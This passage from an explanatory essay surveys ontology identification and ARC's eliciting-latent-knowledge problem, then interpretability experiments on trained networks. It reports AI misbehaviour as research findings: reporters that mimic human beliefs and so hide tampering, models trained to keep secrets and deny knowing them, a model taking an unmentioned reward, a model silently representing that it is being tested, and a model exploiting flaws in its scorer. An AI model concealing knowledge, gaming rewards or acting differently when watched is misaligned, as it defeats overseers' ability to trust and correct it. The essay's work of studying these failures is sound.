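The theorem does not give Bob a way to calculate Alice's variable from his own. If his variables fill a terabyte of memory, the function that gives hers may be very hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The happiness of a missing friend may be an example, since no single observation is likely to reveal it.

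The agent also cannot use natural latents to distinguish program B's guard from the wheel, because both produce the same bits. If it also had a microphone, it might find a latent shared by the sensor readings and the sound of footsteps, and that latent would be closer to "guard".

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* adapts the theory to agents that predict with the shortest programs they can find. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one. The bartender points to a drawing of it to check, then brings another drink of the same kind. The puzzle is how they can agree on what counts as the same kind after so little communication. If the bartender had sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer might have pointed at a blue drink and received a pink one.

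In this version, Λ is a string that encodes what drinks of one kind have in common, and each drink has another string for its individual details. Mediation means that Λ and all the details together are close to the shortest description of all the drinks. Redundancy means that Λ and the details of any one drink are close to the shortest description of that drink alone. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program can convert one string into the other, which is more useful than knowing only that some function can.

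The result depends on the strong assumptions that both agents run their programs on the same machine, rely on the same background knowledge and have already divided the scene into individual drinks. Even then, a suitable Λ might not exist.

Sam Eisenstat's newer theory, condensation, covers models with many latent variables. *A Summary of Condensation* illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. A good model has separate variables for the clusters, the groups and the shape that all the clusters share. For any selection of points, the variables that affect them should together contain little more information than the points themselves. Two models that meet this condition perfectly will agree on each concept, as long as we treat the concept as including the broader ones above it. The agreement between natural latents is a special case.

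Demski reviewed the theory in *Condensation* (2025) and contrasts it with compression in a follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*. Compression mixes all the information together, whereas condensation sorts it into pieces so that a typical question can be answered from only a few of them. This is a problem for Chaitin's view that comprehension is compression. A universal mixture gives more weight to short programs whether or not they keep the information about guards in one place.

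### Caring about computations

All these methods look for a match between variables or states. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) instead defines an agent's values in terms of which computations the universe runs and what they output. Each hypothesis can describe the physical world in its own way, because the agent's values do not refer to that description.

Kosoy and Appel consider translating each hypothesis's physical states into the things the agent values, as de Blanc's method does. They object that this makes some absurd hypotheses too simple. Once a hypothesis includes a translation that identifies paperclips, only a little more code is needed to make a constant of physics double whenever all paperclips are red.

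Their approach needs a test for whether a universe is running a program, which Kosoy explains in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The test compares what the hypothesis predicts about the physical world if the program outputs 0 with what it predicts if the program outputs 1. If the predictions are the same, there is no reason to think that the program is running. If no physical state is possible in both cases, the program is certainly running.

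When the distributions of what is observed under different outputs partly overlap, the amount of overlap gives a lower bound on the probability that the universe is running the program. Suppose the program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen displays the output correctly 90% of the time and the other digit the rest of the time. The probabilities of seeing 0 and 1 are 0.9 and 0.1 if the output is 0, and 0.1 and 0.9 if it is 1. These two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the probability that the universe is running the program is at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

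The test works only if the agent is uncertain about the output. An agent that already knows 2 + 2 = 4 has nothing to compare, and the test would count that sum as running everywhere. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory represents this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of just one. The agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

To build a diamond maximiser this way, the designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, such as classical chemistry. The agent then wants the universe to run computations that simulate this theory and contain a lot of diamond. It doesn't have to search its new model for carbon atoms, but its best hypothesis must still connect the physical world with those computations, and Kosoy and Appel accept that this may not happen. They also leave open what to do if the chosen theory involves chance.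 They work out a simpler case in more detail, in which the agent wants as many gliders as possible. Gliders are small patterns that move across the grid of cells in Conway's Game of Life.

When a commenter asked how the theory solves ontology identification, Kosoy replied that it does so by asserting that computations are the correct ontology. This gives a definite answer in the two-readings example, where eight of program A's ten diamonds belong to a computer model someone is running. If that model runs the chosen physics, all ten diamonds count and the agent takes action 1, which would not suit someone who wanted diamonds for a drill. In the interview, Kosoy says that for such an agent there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it, and grants that some people will find this objectionable.

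A stranger consequence of the theory is that the agent's values can only favour more computation, never less, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. A more detailed description of the universe might always reveal more programs running, so the agent can never be sure that a particular program is not running. Since it assumes the worst, it gains nothing by wanting a program not to run. It therefore cannot want a suffering person's mind to stop running, and it must rank the destruction of everything as the worst outcome.

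Kosoy and Appel regard this as the most objectionable feature of the theory. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. According to an edit to the original post, there seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle.

### Who does the recognising?

These methods differ in how much the designer has to supply. De Blanc's agent can carry out its own search and then has a way to tell which cell of the new corridor is the right end. But it depends on an old model that its programmers wrote and understood. An agent that starts with only opaque programs has no such model to translate into.

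A physicalist agent can identify itself in a hypothesis without a definition from its designers, because it knows its own source code and can test whether the hypothesis describes a universe that runs that code. In Kosoy's example, the agent asks whether a universe contains it looking at a red room. It imagines raising its left hand on seeing the room, then its right, and checks whether the hypothesis predicts different physical worlds for the two actions. The agent still needs a definition from its designers to find diamonds.

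Natural latents come closest to giving the agent a new concept of its own. The customer in the bar starts without a category for the drink, finds one by comparing examples, and can then use it to order and to predict what will arrive. This recognition is limited, because the customer may still not know what is in the drink.

A perfect method for finding diamonds in a hypothesis might still not enable the agent to recognise them. A designer could put the method in a separate module that counts the diamonds in each hypothesis and passes only the total to the part of the agent that chooses actions. That part could maximise the total as AIXI maximises reward. The agent might then fill the world with diamonds and still be unable to say which of two stones was a diamond, unless it could also put that question to the module and use the answer.

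## Can a predictor be trained to report what it represents?

Designers might be able to train the module that finds diamonds instead of writing it by hand. They would give it a predictor's internal state and reward it for correctly answering questions about the world. A program trained this way is called a reporter. With a good reporter, people could get answers from a predictor whose internal state they cannot interpret.

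The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this idea into a research problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a reporter to pass on facts that the predictor uses but does not show in its forecasts.

### The SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. A predictor takes the camera's latest images and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast video looks good to people.

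A video can look good even if the diamond is gone. For example, a sequence of actions might let a robber put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and then take the real one. Extra cameras would make this harder, but a capable enough system might find a plan that fooled them all.

The predictor's state must represent the screen somehow, or the forecast would show an empty pedestal. A reporter could read that state and answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it answered no, people could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

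### Two reporters that pass the same test

Christiano and colleagues study what training might produce by imagining that the predictor and the person both use Bayesian networks, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for the material at every point in space. The person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

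The desired reporter is the direct translator, which searches the predictor's variables for the points where there is diamond and converts those positions into one of the person's values. The worrying alternative is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor's state and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

Here is how each would answer the question about the pedestal:

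| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a screen with a visible edge | A diamond and the edge of a screen | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect screen | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can tell what happened in the first three cases, so they can use those cases for training. Both reporters answer all three correctly, and a thousand more cases of these kinds would not distinguish them, because both would still match every correct label. The same problem arose with the two readings of program A, which disagreed about how many diamonds it contained. Training will produce whichever reporter the procedure finds more easily.

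The two reporters would give different answers only in the fourth case, which people would label "yes". If such cases ended up in the training data, training would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly and favour the human simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other looks for a conceivable predictor for which the method would produce a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject the method. They use this strict standard because they fear that methods that work on today's systems could fail suddenly on more capable ones.

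One proposal is to collect harder cases by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

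Training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would get every training case right and still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a predictor might uncover useful patterns faster than any science people can follow. People could also adopt whatever model predicts best, but that model might have no variable for diamonds, so they would face the problem of ontology identification again.

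Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the direct translator can be even more complicated. In an example based on the Game of Life, people see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and they explain these numbers with a few kinds of moving object. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for every kind of object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns, while the human simulator hardly grows.

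Penalising slow reporters has a different weakness. A robber might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save time by saying then that the diamond is safe.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary. If two plans lead to the same video but only one leaves the diamond in place, the human simulator must give the same answer for both, whereas the direct translator gives different answers.

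A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a source of arbitrary numbers. Suppose 1,000 plans lead to the same video, the diamond is gone in 100 of them, and a person who saw the video would put the chance of theft at 10%. The direct translator answers "no" for exactly the 100 plans with a theft. The seeded reporter answers "no" for about 100 plans picked at random. Its answers vary just as much, but only about ten of those plans involve a theft. On the training cases people are certain of the answer, so the seed makes no difference and all the reporter's answers are still marked correct.

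A more successful proposal was to penalise sudden changes in the answers. Suppose the screen goes up faster in each of ten robberies, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The world has barely changed since the ninth robbery, so the direct translator answers "no" both times, but the human simulator switches to "yes". The Alignment Research Center gave this idea a prize but found a counterexample to it too. The predictor might describe the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what it describes. The direct translator's answers would then change suddenly as well.

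These counterexamples show how a method could fail, not how likely it is to fail with a real predictor. Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to use a powerful system now, they would train many different reporters and reject any plan if even one of them reported tampering. This needs only one good reporter, but there may not be one.

### Interpretations that make the teacher right

Suppose we could guarantee that a reporter translates the predictor's state, using a dictionary that pairs human words with parts of that state. Training would still select the dictionary by how well its translations matched the teacher's answers, and many wrong dictionaries might produce a perfect match.

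Some would match the labels by luck. Imagine that a predictor's state includes a million on-off variables that are set at random and have nothing to do with the diamond. If the teacher has labelled 20 cases, each variable has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all the labels, so about one should match. With 40 labels, it is very unlikely that any of them would match. But a dictionary entry might combine three variables, for example by checking whether an odd number of them are on. There are about 1.7 × 10^17 such combinations, and about 150,000 of them should match all 40 labels.

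More labels and a preference for simple dictionaries would remove most of these coincidences, but they would not rule out a reporter that predicts what the teacher would say and then constructs a dictionary that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true of some collection of objects, and the numbers in a large predictor could serve as those objects. Newman's argument about structure and Putnam's about reference raise the same difficulty. This reporter technically translates, and its answers are true according to its dictionary, but they only repeat what people already believe.

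Someone translating between two human languages can ask speakers of both whether a sentence is right. The predictor can't be used to check the reporter's translations in this way, so something else has to tie the reporter to the predictor's workings. One suggestion is to train the reporter on the judgments of researchers who study those workings directly, and to follow each representation from when it first appears in training. History helps fix the meaning of names in a similar way. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846.

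Such a reporter would copy the researchers' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues also point out that the researchers need a way to decide which interpretations are correct. This is fairly easy if a single variable represents the diamond, but much harder if the dictionary has to be more complicated than the predictor.

### Matching every reasonable interpretation

Christiano earlier proposed a way to avoid choosing one correct dictionary. *Towards formalizing universality* considers an overseer, such as a team of people with AI assistants, who answers questions about a computation. It examines whether the overseer is better informed than the computation, without first deciding what the computation believes.

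There are many ways to ascribe beliefs to a computation. A chess program's moves suggest beliefs about which positions are good if we assume it is trying to win, but beliefs about people if we assume it is trying to play like a person. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, we could say it knows the number is prime. Christiano does not claim that any of these accounts is the right one, but the overseer has to do at least as well as all the reasonable ones.

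To define "at least as well", we need a third party to act as judge. Let E be the judge's expectations, E₁ the overseer's, and E₂ the expectations that some interpretation ascribes to the computation. The overseer dominates the computation on that interpretation if

E(X | Φ) = E(E₁(X) | Φ)

for every quantity X with a limited range and every suitably simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂. This means that whatever the judge learns about the two sets of beliefs, the judge still trusts the overseer's. Suppose the overseer gives a 30% chance that the diamond is in the vault, and an interpretation of the predictor gives 90%. If the judge hears both numbers and settles on 30%, the overseer has passed this test. If the judge settles on 60%, the predictor's state seems to contain some evidence that the overseer missed.

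An overseer is universal if it dominates every computation on every reasonable interpretation. No fixed overseer could do this for computations of every size, so Christiano allows it more resources for more complex computations, and hopes it will need only slightly more than the computation itself uses.

Absurd interpretations cause little trouble. We could interpret an adding machine as having beliefs about what pleases God, but nothing the machine does would make those beliefs accurate, so the judge has no reason to trust them over the overseer's. A universal overseer would need beliefs about guards and wheels good enough that neither interpretation of program B, as being about a guard or about a turning wheel, could improve on them. It would not have to decide which interpretation is right.

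The definition depends on the word "reasonable". Christiano's rough test is that the interpretation must not do the hard work, which would exclude a dictionary built to fit answers worked out in advance. But the test has no precise version. The definition also depends on the judge, because an overseer that lacks even one fact the judge knows will fail to meet it.

Universality also requires recognition. If a program simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking, we can reasonably interpret it as having beliefs about Alice and Bob. To match those beliefs, the overseer must search for hypotheses that connect atoms with people. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than finding the program. He worries most about programs that predict well by methods nobody can explain, because an overseer cannot simply ignore a method that works.

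### When there is nothing to translate

A direct translator is possible only if the predictor's knowledge can be translated into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues admit they cannot say precisely what the translation should do, or even why we should expect one to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the person's model both predict well because both correspond to the world. A translator could then map the predictor's model to the world, and the world to the person's model.

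This is plausible for a predictor that works out what the robber does, but other predictors may have much less to translate. If a predictor looked up its videos in a table, a real diamond and a perfect picture of one might lead to the same internal state. In that case, no direct translator would exist, and a human simulator would do as well as any reporter could, without leaving out anything the predictor represents. Training a reporter can help people recognise what a hypothesis represents, but it can't add distinctions that the hypothesis lacks.

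In other cases, the predictor makes distinctions that people don't. Before 1863, people used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, without knowing they were different. Suppose the vault had held jadeite in 1763, and the predictor forecast a process that would turn it into nephrite. An honest reporter would say yes if asked whether the jade was still there. That answer would be correct in the language of 1763, but would leave out something the owner might have cared about.

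Human concepts may also be partly wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and a predictor that represents viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the researchers would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because the pattern that people attribute to miasma has a real cause. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the reporter should say that there was no miasma. But the researchers would not reject a training method for getting this wrong, because the concept of miasma is too vague to make the right answer clear.

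An appendix to ARC's report explains how its problem differs from earlier work on ontology identification. That work often looked for a translation that would stay reliable in strange new situations, and focused on borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. ARC's problem requires correct answers only in cases as clear as whether a diamond has been stolen. If something happens that people have no concept for, the reporter is allowed to attribute it to chance. ARC hopes that a system that keeps people safe can leave the harder questions for them to settle later. ARC also assumes less about the predictor, which might not contain anything we would usually call a model of the world.

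The same appendix describes a fault in de Blanc's method, which translates between models by matching their behaviour, that is like the human simulator's. Suppose that in the new model a screen hides an empty pedestal. Translating this state into the old model as "the diamond is on the pedestal" gives exactly the predictions the old model would make from that picture. The search therefore selects this translation over the correct one, in which the diamond is gone and a screen is in the way.

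Shiller, one of the prize-winners, adds that beliefs are hard to distinguish from other representations. For example, a predictor might represent a theft only to work out what would happen if one occurred. A reporter that found this representation and translated it perfectly could still be wrong to report a theft.

### From reporters to explanations

Late in 2021 Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem can be solved at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had changed its approach. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking at why the predictor expects to see a diamond. In ordinary cases, part of the explanation is that the diamond stays where it is. If that explanation does not account for a new forecast, people should be suspicious, even if the video looks the same.

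This could protect the diamond without a dictionary, because the detector, which might have no concept of a diamond, would only have to detect when the predictor predicted the picture for an unusual reason. But the usual reason could depend on an alien concept that has matched "diamond" in every case so far and that people would reject if they understood it. The detector would then raise no alarm when that concept stopped matching "diamond".

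The method needs a definition of an explanation that applies to large neural networks. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discusses ARC's attempt to build one from heuristic arguments, which make a mathematical conclusion plausible without proving it. In the 2025 post series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a theorist who had worked at ARC for more than a year explains why they became sceptical. One difficulty is that no manageable explanation can cover everything a network does, so something has to ensure that it covers rare dangerous behaviour and leaves out the many details that don't matter.

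Christiano, who had just returned to run ARC, replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers to most of these questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as an ambitious bet on finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect and correct misalignment. According to PulseAugur's June 2026 summary of the updated agenda, *ARC details AI alignment research pipeline using mechanistic estimators*, ARC wants to monitor a network during training, detect the structures that form in it, and use them to improve an estimate of how the network will behave. The estimate could include the probability of a catastrophic failure that has never appeared in the network's outputs.

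## What have experiments found inside trained predictors?

Researchers have run tests related to ARC's robbery thought experiments on real neural networks. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the network's predictions are good. While processing an input, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which make up its internal state. Nobody decides in advance what the activations will represent.

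Researchers test whether a hypothesis influences a trained network by altering part of an activation and seeing whether the output changes, because the network doesn't keep a list of hypotheses with a weight for each. Recognising the hypothesis requires someone or something that can tell what the activation represents, which could be a researcher, a second network or the network itself.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

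In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict planetary orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's laws. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets at regular intervals. Their network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

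According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the right answer for 1% of the observations. A network that already worked with masses and distances should need few examples to learn to predict the force, but its predictions were poor.

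The researchers then trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of those formulas left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

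The test may explain part of the failure. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse, and a predictor could do very well by continuing ellipses. A light planet's path also hardly depends on its own mass, although the force on it does, so a network that saw only positions had little information about the planets' masses. But it did have the information to work out distances, so it is still striking that three of the formulas leave out distance.

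The network resembles Deutsch's memorised formula, which gives the planets' positions without explaining why they move. Vafa and colleagues tested how the network adapted to new tasks but did not search its activations, so it might still contain some trace of Newton's quantities. They found no sign that it could use them.

An earlier network, built by Lemos and colleagues in 2023, did lead researchers to the law of gravity. Its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it, so they had already supplied the concept of force. The researchers also recognised the law themselves. They used software to turn the network's behaviour into a formula, and they knew which formula to look for.

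### Enough of the board to find a legal move

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without showing it a board. They then trained probes to read the positions of the discs from the network's activations, using small classifiers. The probes worked well, and when the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed. The researchers could therefore recognise a representation that influenced the network's predictions.

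Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that very simple probes recovered the board much better when the researchers labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

Vafa and colleagues used another test on Othello networks and on a simpler example, in which an agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a few labelled sequences. A network that kept track of position should give these two sequences the same label.

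One score measures whether the network treats sequences with the same end position alike, and another measures whether it distinguishes different positions. A perfect network scores 1 on both. The transformer's most likely next move was always legal, but it scored 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older design that reads one step at a time and carries a memory forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In Othello, the networks' top-ranked moves were legal about 90% of the time. But a transformer trained on games scored about 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, the same as an untrained one. Its score for telling different boards apart was 0.62, down from 0.84 before training. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to group boards that allowed the same moves. When they trained one type of network to output the whole board, it often misplaced discs but still got the set of legal moves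 right.

This is consistent with the earlier probes, because a network can represent the board and use that representation to choose moves without using it to learn something new. Networks with better scores also learned other tasks about the board more easily, such as judging which player had more discs. Predicting moves well did not guarantee that a network could answer new questions about the board, which is part of recognising it.

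Grau-Moya and colleagues came closer to building a universal mixture in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), where they trained networks on the output of random programs. Larger networks predicted better, and some of the skill carried over to other kinds of sequence. The experiment did not test whether the networks represented the programs, which were not about anything themselves.

### Facts that a model denies knowing

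Language models learn to predict human-written text, so their training data, unlike the orbit network's, includes the names of the concepts people use. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. A probe or a second network might be able to detect a model's concepts even when its answers do not reveal them.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a model's representation of truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They searched the activations for a direction that was consistent, meaning that the probabilities it gave to a statement and its denial added up to one. The following year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many other features meet this condition. In one of their experiments, the method found the opinion of a character in the text instead of the right answer. A human simulator would pass a consistency test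 for the same reason.

More recent experiments avoid some of this difficulty by training a fact into a model, so that the researchers know what to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one set of models to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The word did not appear in the training examples. Other models learned to answer as though the user were a woman, or a man, while denying knowing the user's gender. Another learned to follow a coded instruction without revealing the instruction.

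The researchers first checked that the secrets affected the models' behaviour. For example, they asked each model with a secret word to give hints about a word of its choice, to see whether the hints would be about the secret word. On tests like this, the models did about as well as ordinary models that had been given the secret openly. Ordinary models without the secret performed at or near chance.

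Cywiński and colleagues then gave clues to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret. In the most effective methods, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model with the secret continue, or had that model write the user's next message. Methods that read activations also helped, but less.

This suggests that the models could recognise their secrets, at least well enough to name them, and that their training had mostly taught them not to name them when speaking as the assistant. But this was an easier case than recognising an unfamiliar hypothesis, because the secrets were ordinary words and facts, the smaller model had information about what kind of secret to look for, and the word could sometimes be guessed from the hints alone.

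### Asking a second network

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to accept another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. ARC would call the trained copy a reporter. The work built on *LatentQA*, which introduced a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers.

The training used about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, such as to behave like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle was given activations from a short piece of text and had to predict the words before or after it. None of the activations came from models with secrets trained into them.

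Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models. An oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles did at least as well as the best methods that didn't use activations.

The oracles could also help show how further training had changed a model. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same harmless prompt through a model before and after this training, and gave an oracle the difference between the activations. In one case the oracle identified the training data as risky financial advice, although the prompt had nothing to do with money.

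In these experiments the oracle does the recognising. A correct answer shows that the activations contain the information and that a second network can put it into words, but not that the first model could do so or that the information affects what that model does. For the secrets, the evidence that the information has an effect comes from separate checks by Cywiński and colleagues.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also get the right answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and then reading that text. Such an oracle would be much like a human simulator, because it would fail whenever the model represented something that the text did not reveal. The secret words are a useful test for this because they do not appear in the text. The paper tries to improve oracles by giving them activations from several stages of processing and several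 positions in the text, but it predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task.

### Turning activations into text and back

Training an oracle on questions requires answers that researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a method that doesn't need them, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

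The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, so that the descriptions would start out readable. The rebuilt activations then accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the originals, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

The two copies might have developed a private code in which words did not have their usual meanings. The text could then fit the activations perfectly and still mislead a human reader, which would be a practical version of the problem with dictionaries. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

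The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured anything that influenced the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and descriptions of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the descriptions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt activations from the old and new descriptions and added the difference between them to the model's activation. This changed the planned rhyme as intended in about half the attempts.

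Adding "mouse" to a description might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", so another experiment is more informative. Researchers asked the model for a random odd number and included a line of code showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers then changed the description to say that even numbers would bring a penalty. Adding the resulting difference to the activation made odd numbers much more common, and had a larger effect than a random change. The description had therefore captured something about the reward that influenced the model's choice.

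The descriptions also helped researchers find a flaw in the training data that they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This prompted the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

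However, the descriptions often contain false details, and further training did not make these less frequent. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers could measure reliability only for claims about the text, because they could check those against the text itself. There is no similar way to check a claim about what the model believes.

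For beliefs, the researchers had to rely on indirect evidence. They looked for signs in the descriptions that Opus 4.6 represented itself as being in a test. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding conversations they appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts, both of which were about designing tests. In all eleven tests where the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something about being tested, but the percentages do not measure how confident the model was.

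The content of the descriptions also depends on where in the network the activations come from. In one exercise, an AI auditor investigated a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. With descriptions from just before the middle of the network, the auditor could find the root cause without seeing any training data. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea that connected them.

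### What a model uses and what it can report

In all these cases, a researcher or a second network interprets the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) examines which of its own representations a model can report. Anthropic researchers estimated how much each activation raised a Claude model's chance of producing a given word, either immediately or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. The result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. They call this method the Jacobian lens and use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that it identifies.

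For example, the researchers gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the expected answer 70% of the time in two of the Claude models they tested and 54% in a smaller one.

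Replacing the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, animals, months and numbers, such swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Although the method is unreliable, the successes show that the model can use the same concept in different tasks, which the orbit network could not do with force.

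The researchers then looked for information that a model used without passing it through the J-space. They showed the model a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about the passage.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
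| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage, now with a French sentence inserted, changes language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. Every task required information about the language, but the swap affected only the tasks in which the model had to name the language or reason about it.

Another experiment used line length. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

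While the model was continuing the passage, the length of the line influenced its output without entering the J-space. The same model could report the length when asked. Recognition here was an ability that a question could prompt the model to use. By contrast, when an agent uses program B as an opaque hypothesis, B influences its predictions, but no question would get the agent to mention a guard.

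The researchers tested whether the lens finds reportable concepts only because its designers built it to find words. They split the pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variation, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in another item's J-space part put that item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest at the same strength. The J-space therefore seems to have a special role in what the model can report.

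In another test, the researchers blocked the ten most active J-space patterns at each position in the text. Anthropic reports that Claude still interacted normally when it could not use its J-space but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

The lens misses some concepts because it can only find those that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. A concept that people have no word for might not show up at all. The prompts were also about spiders, countries and other familiar things, where the researchers already knew the right answers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they present it as preliminary.

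### Interpretability at the end of 2026

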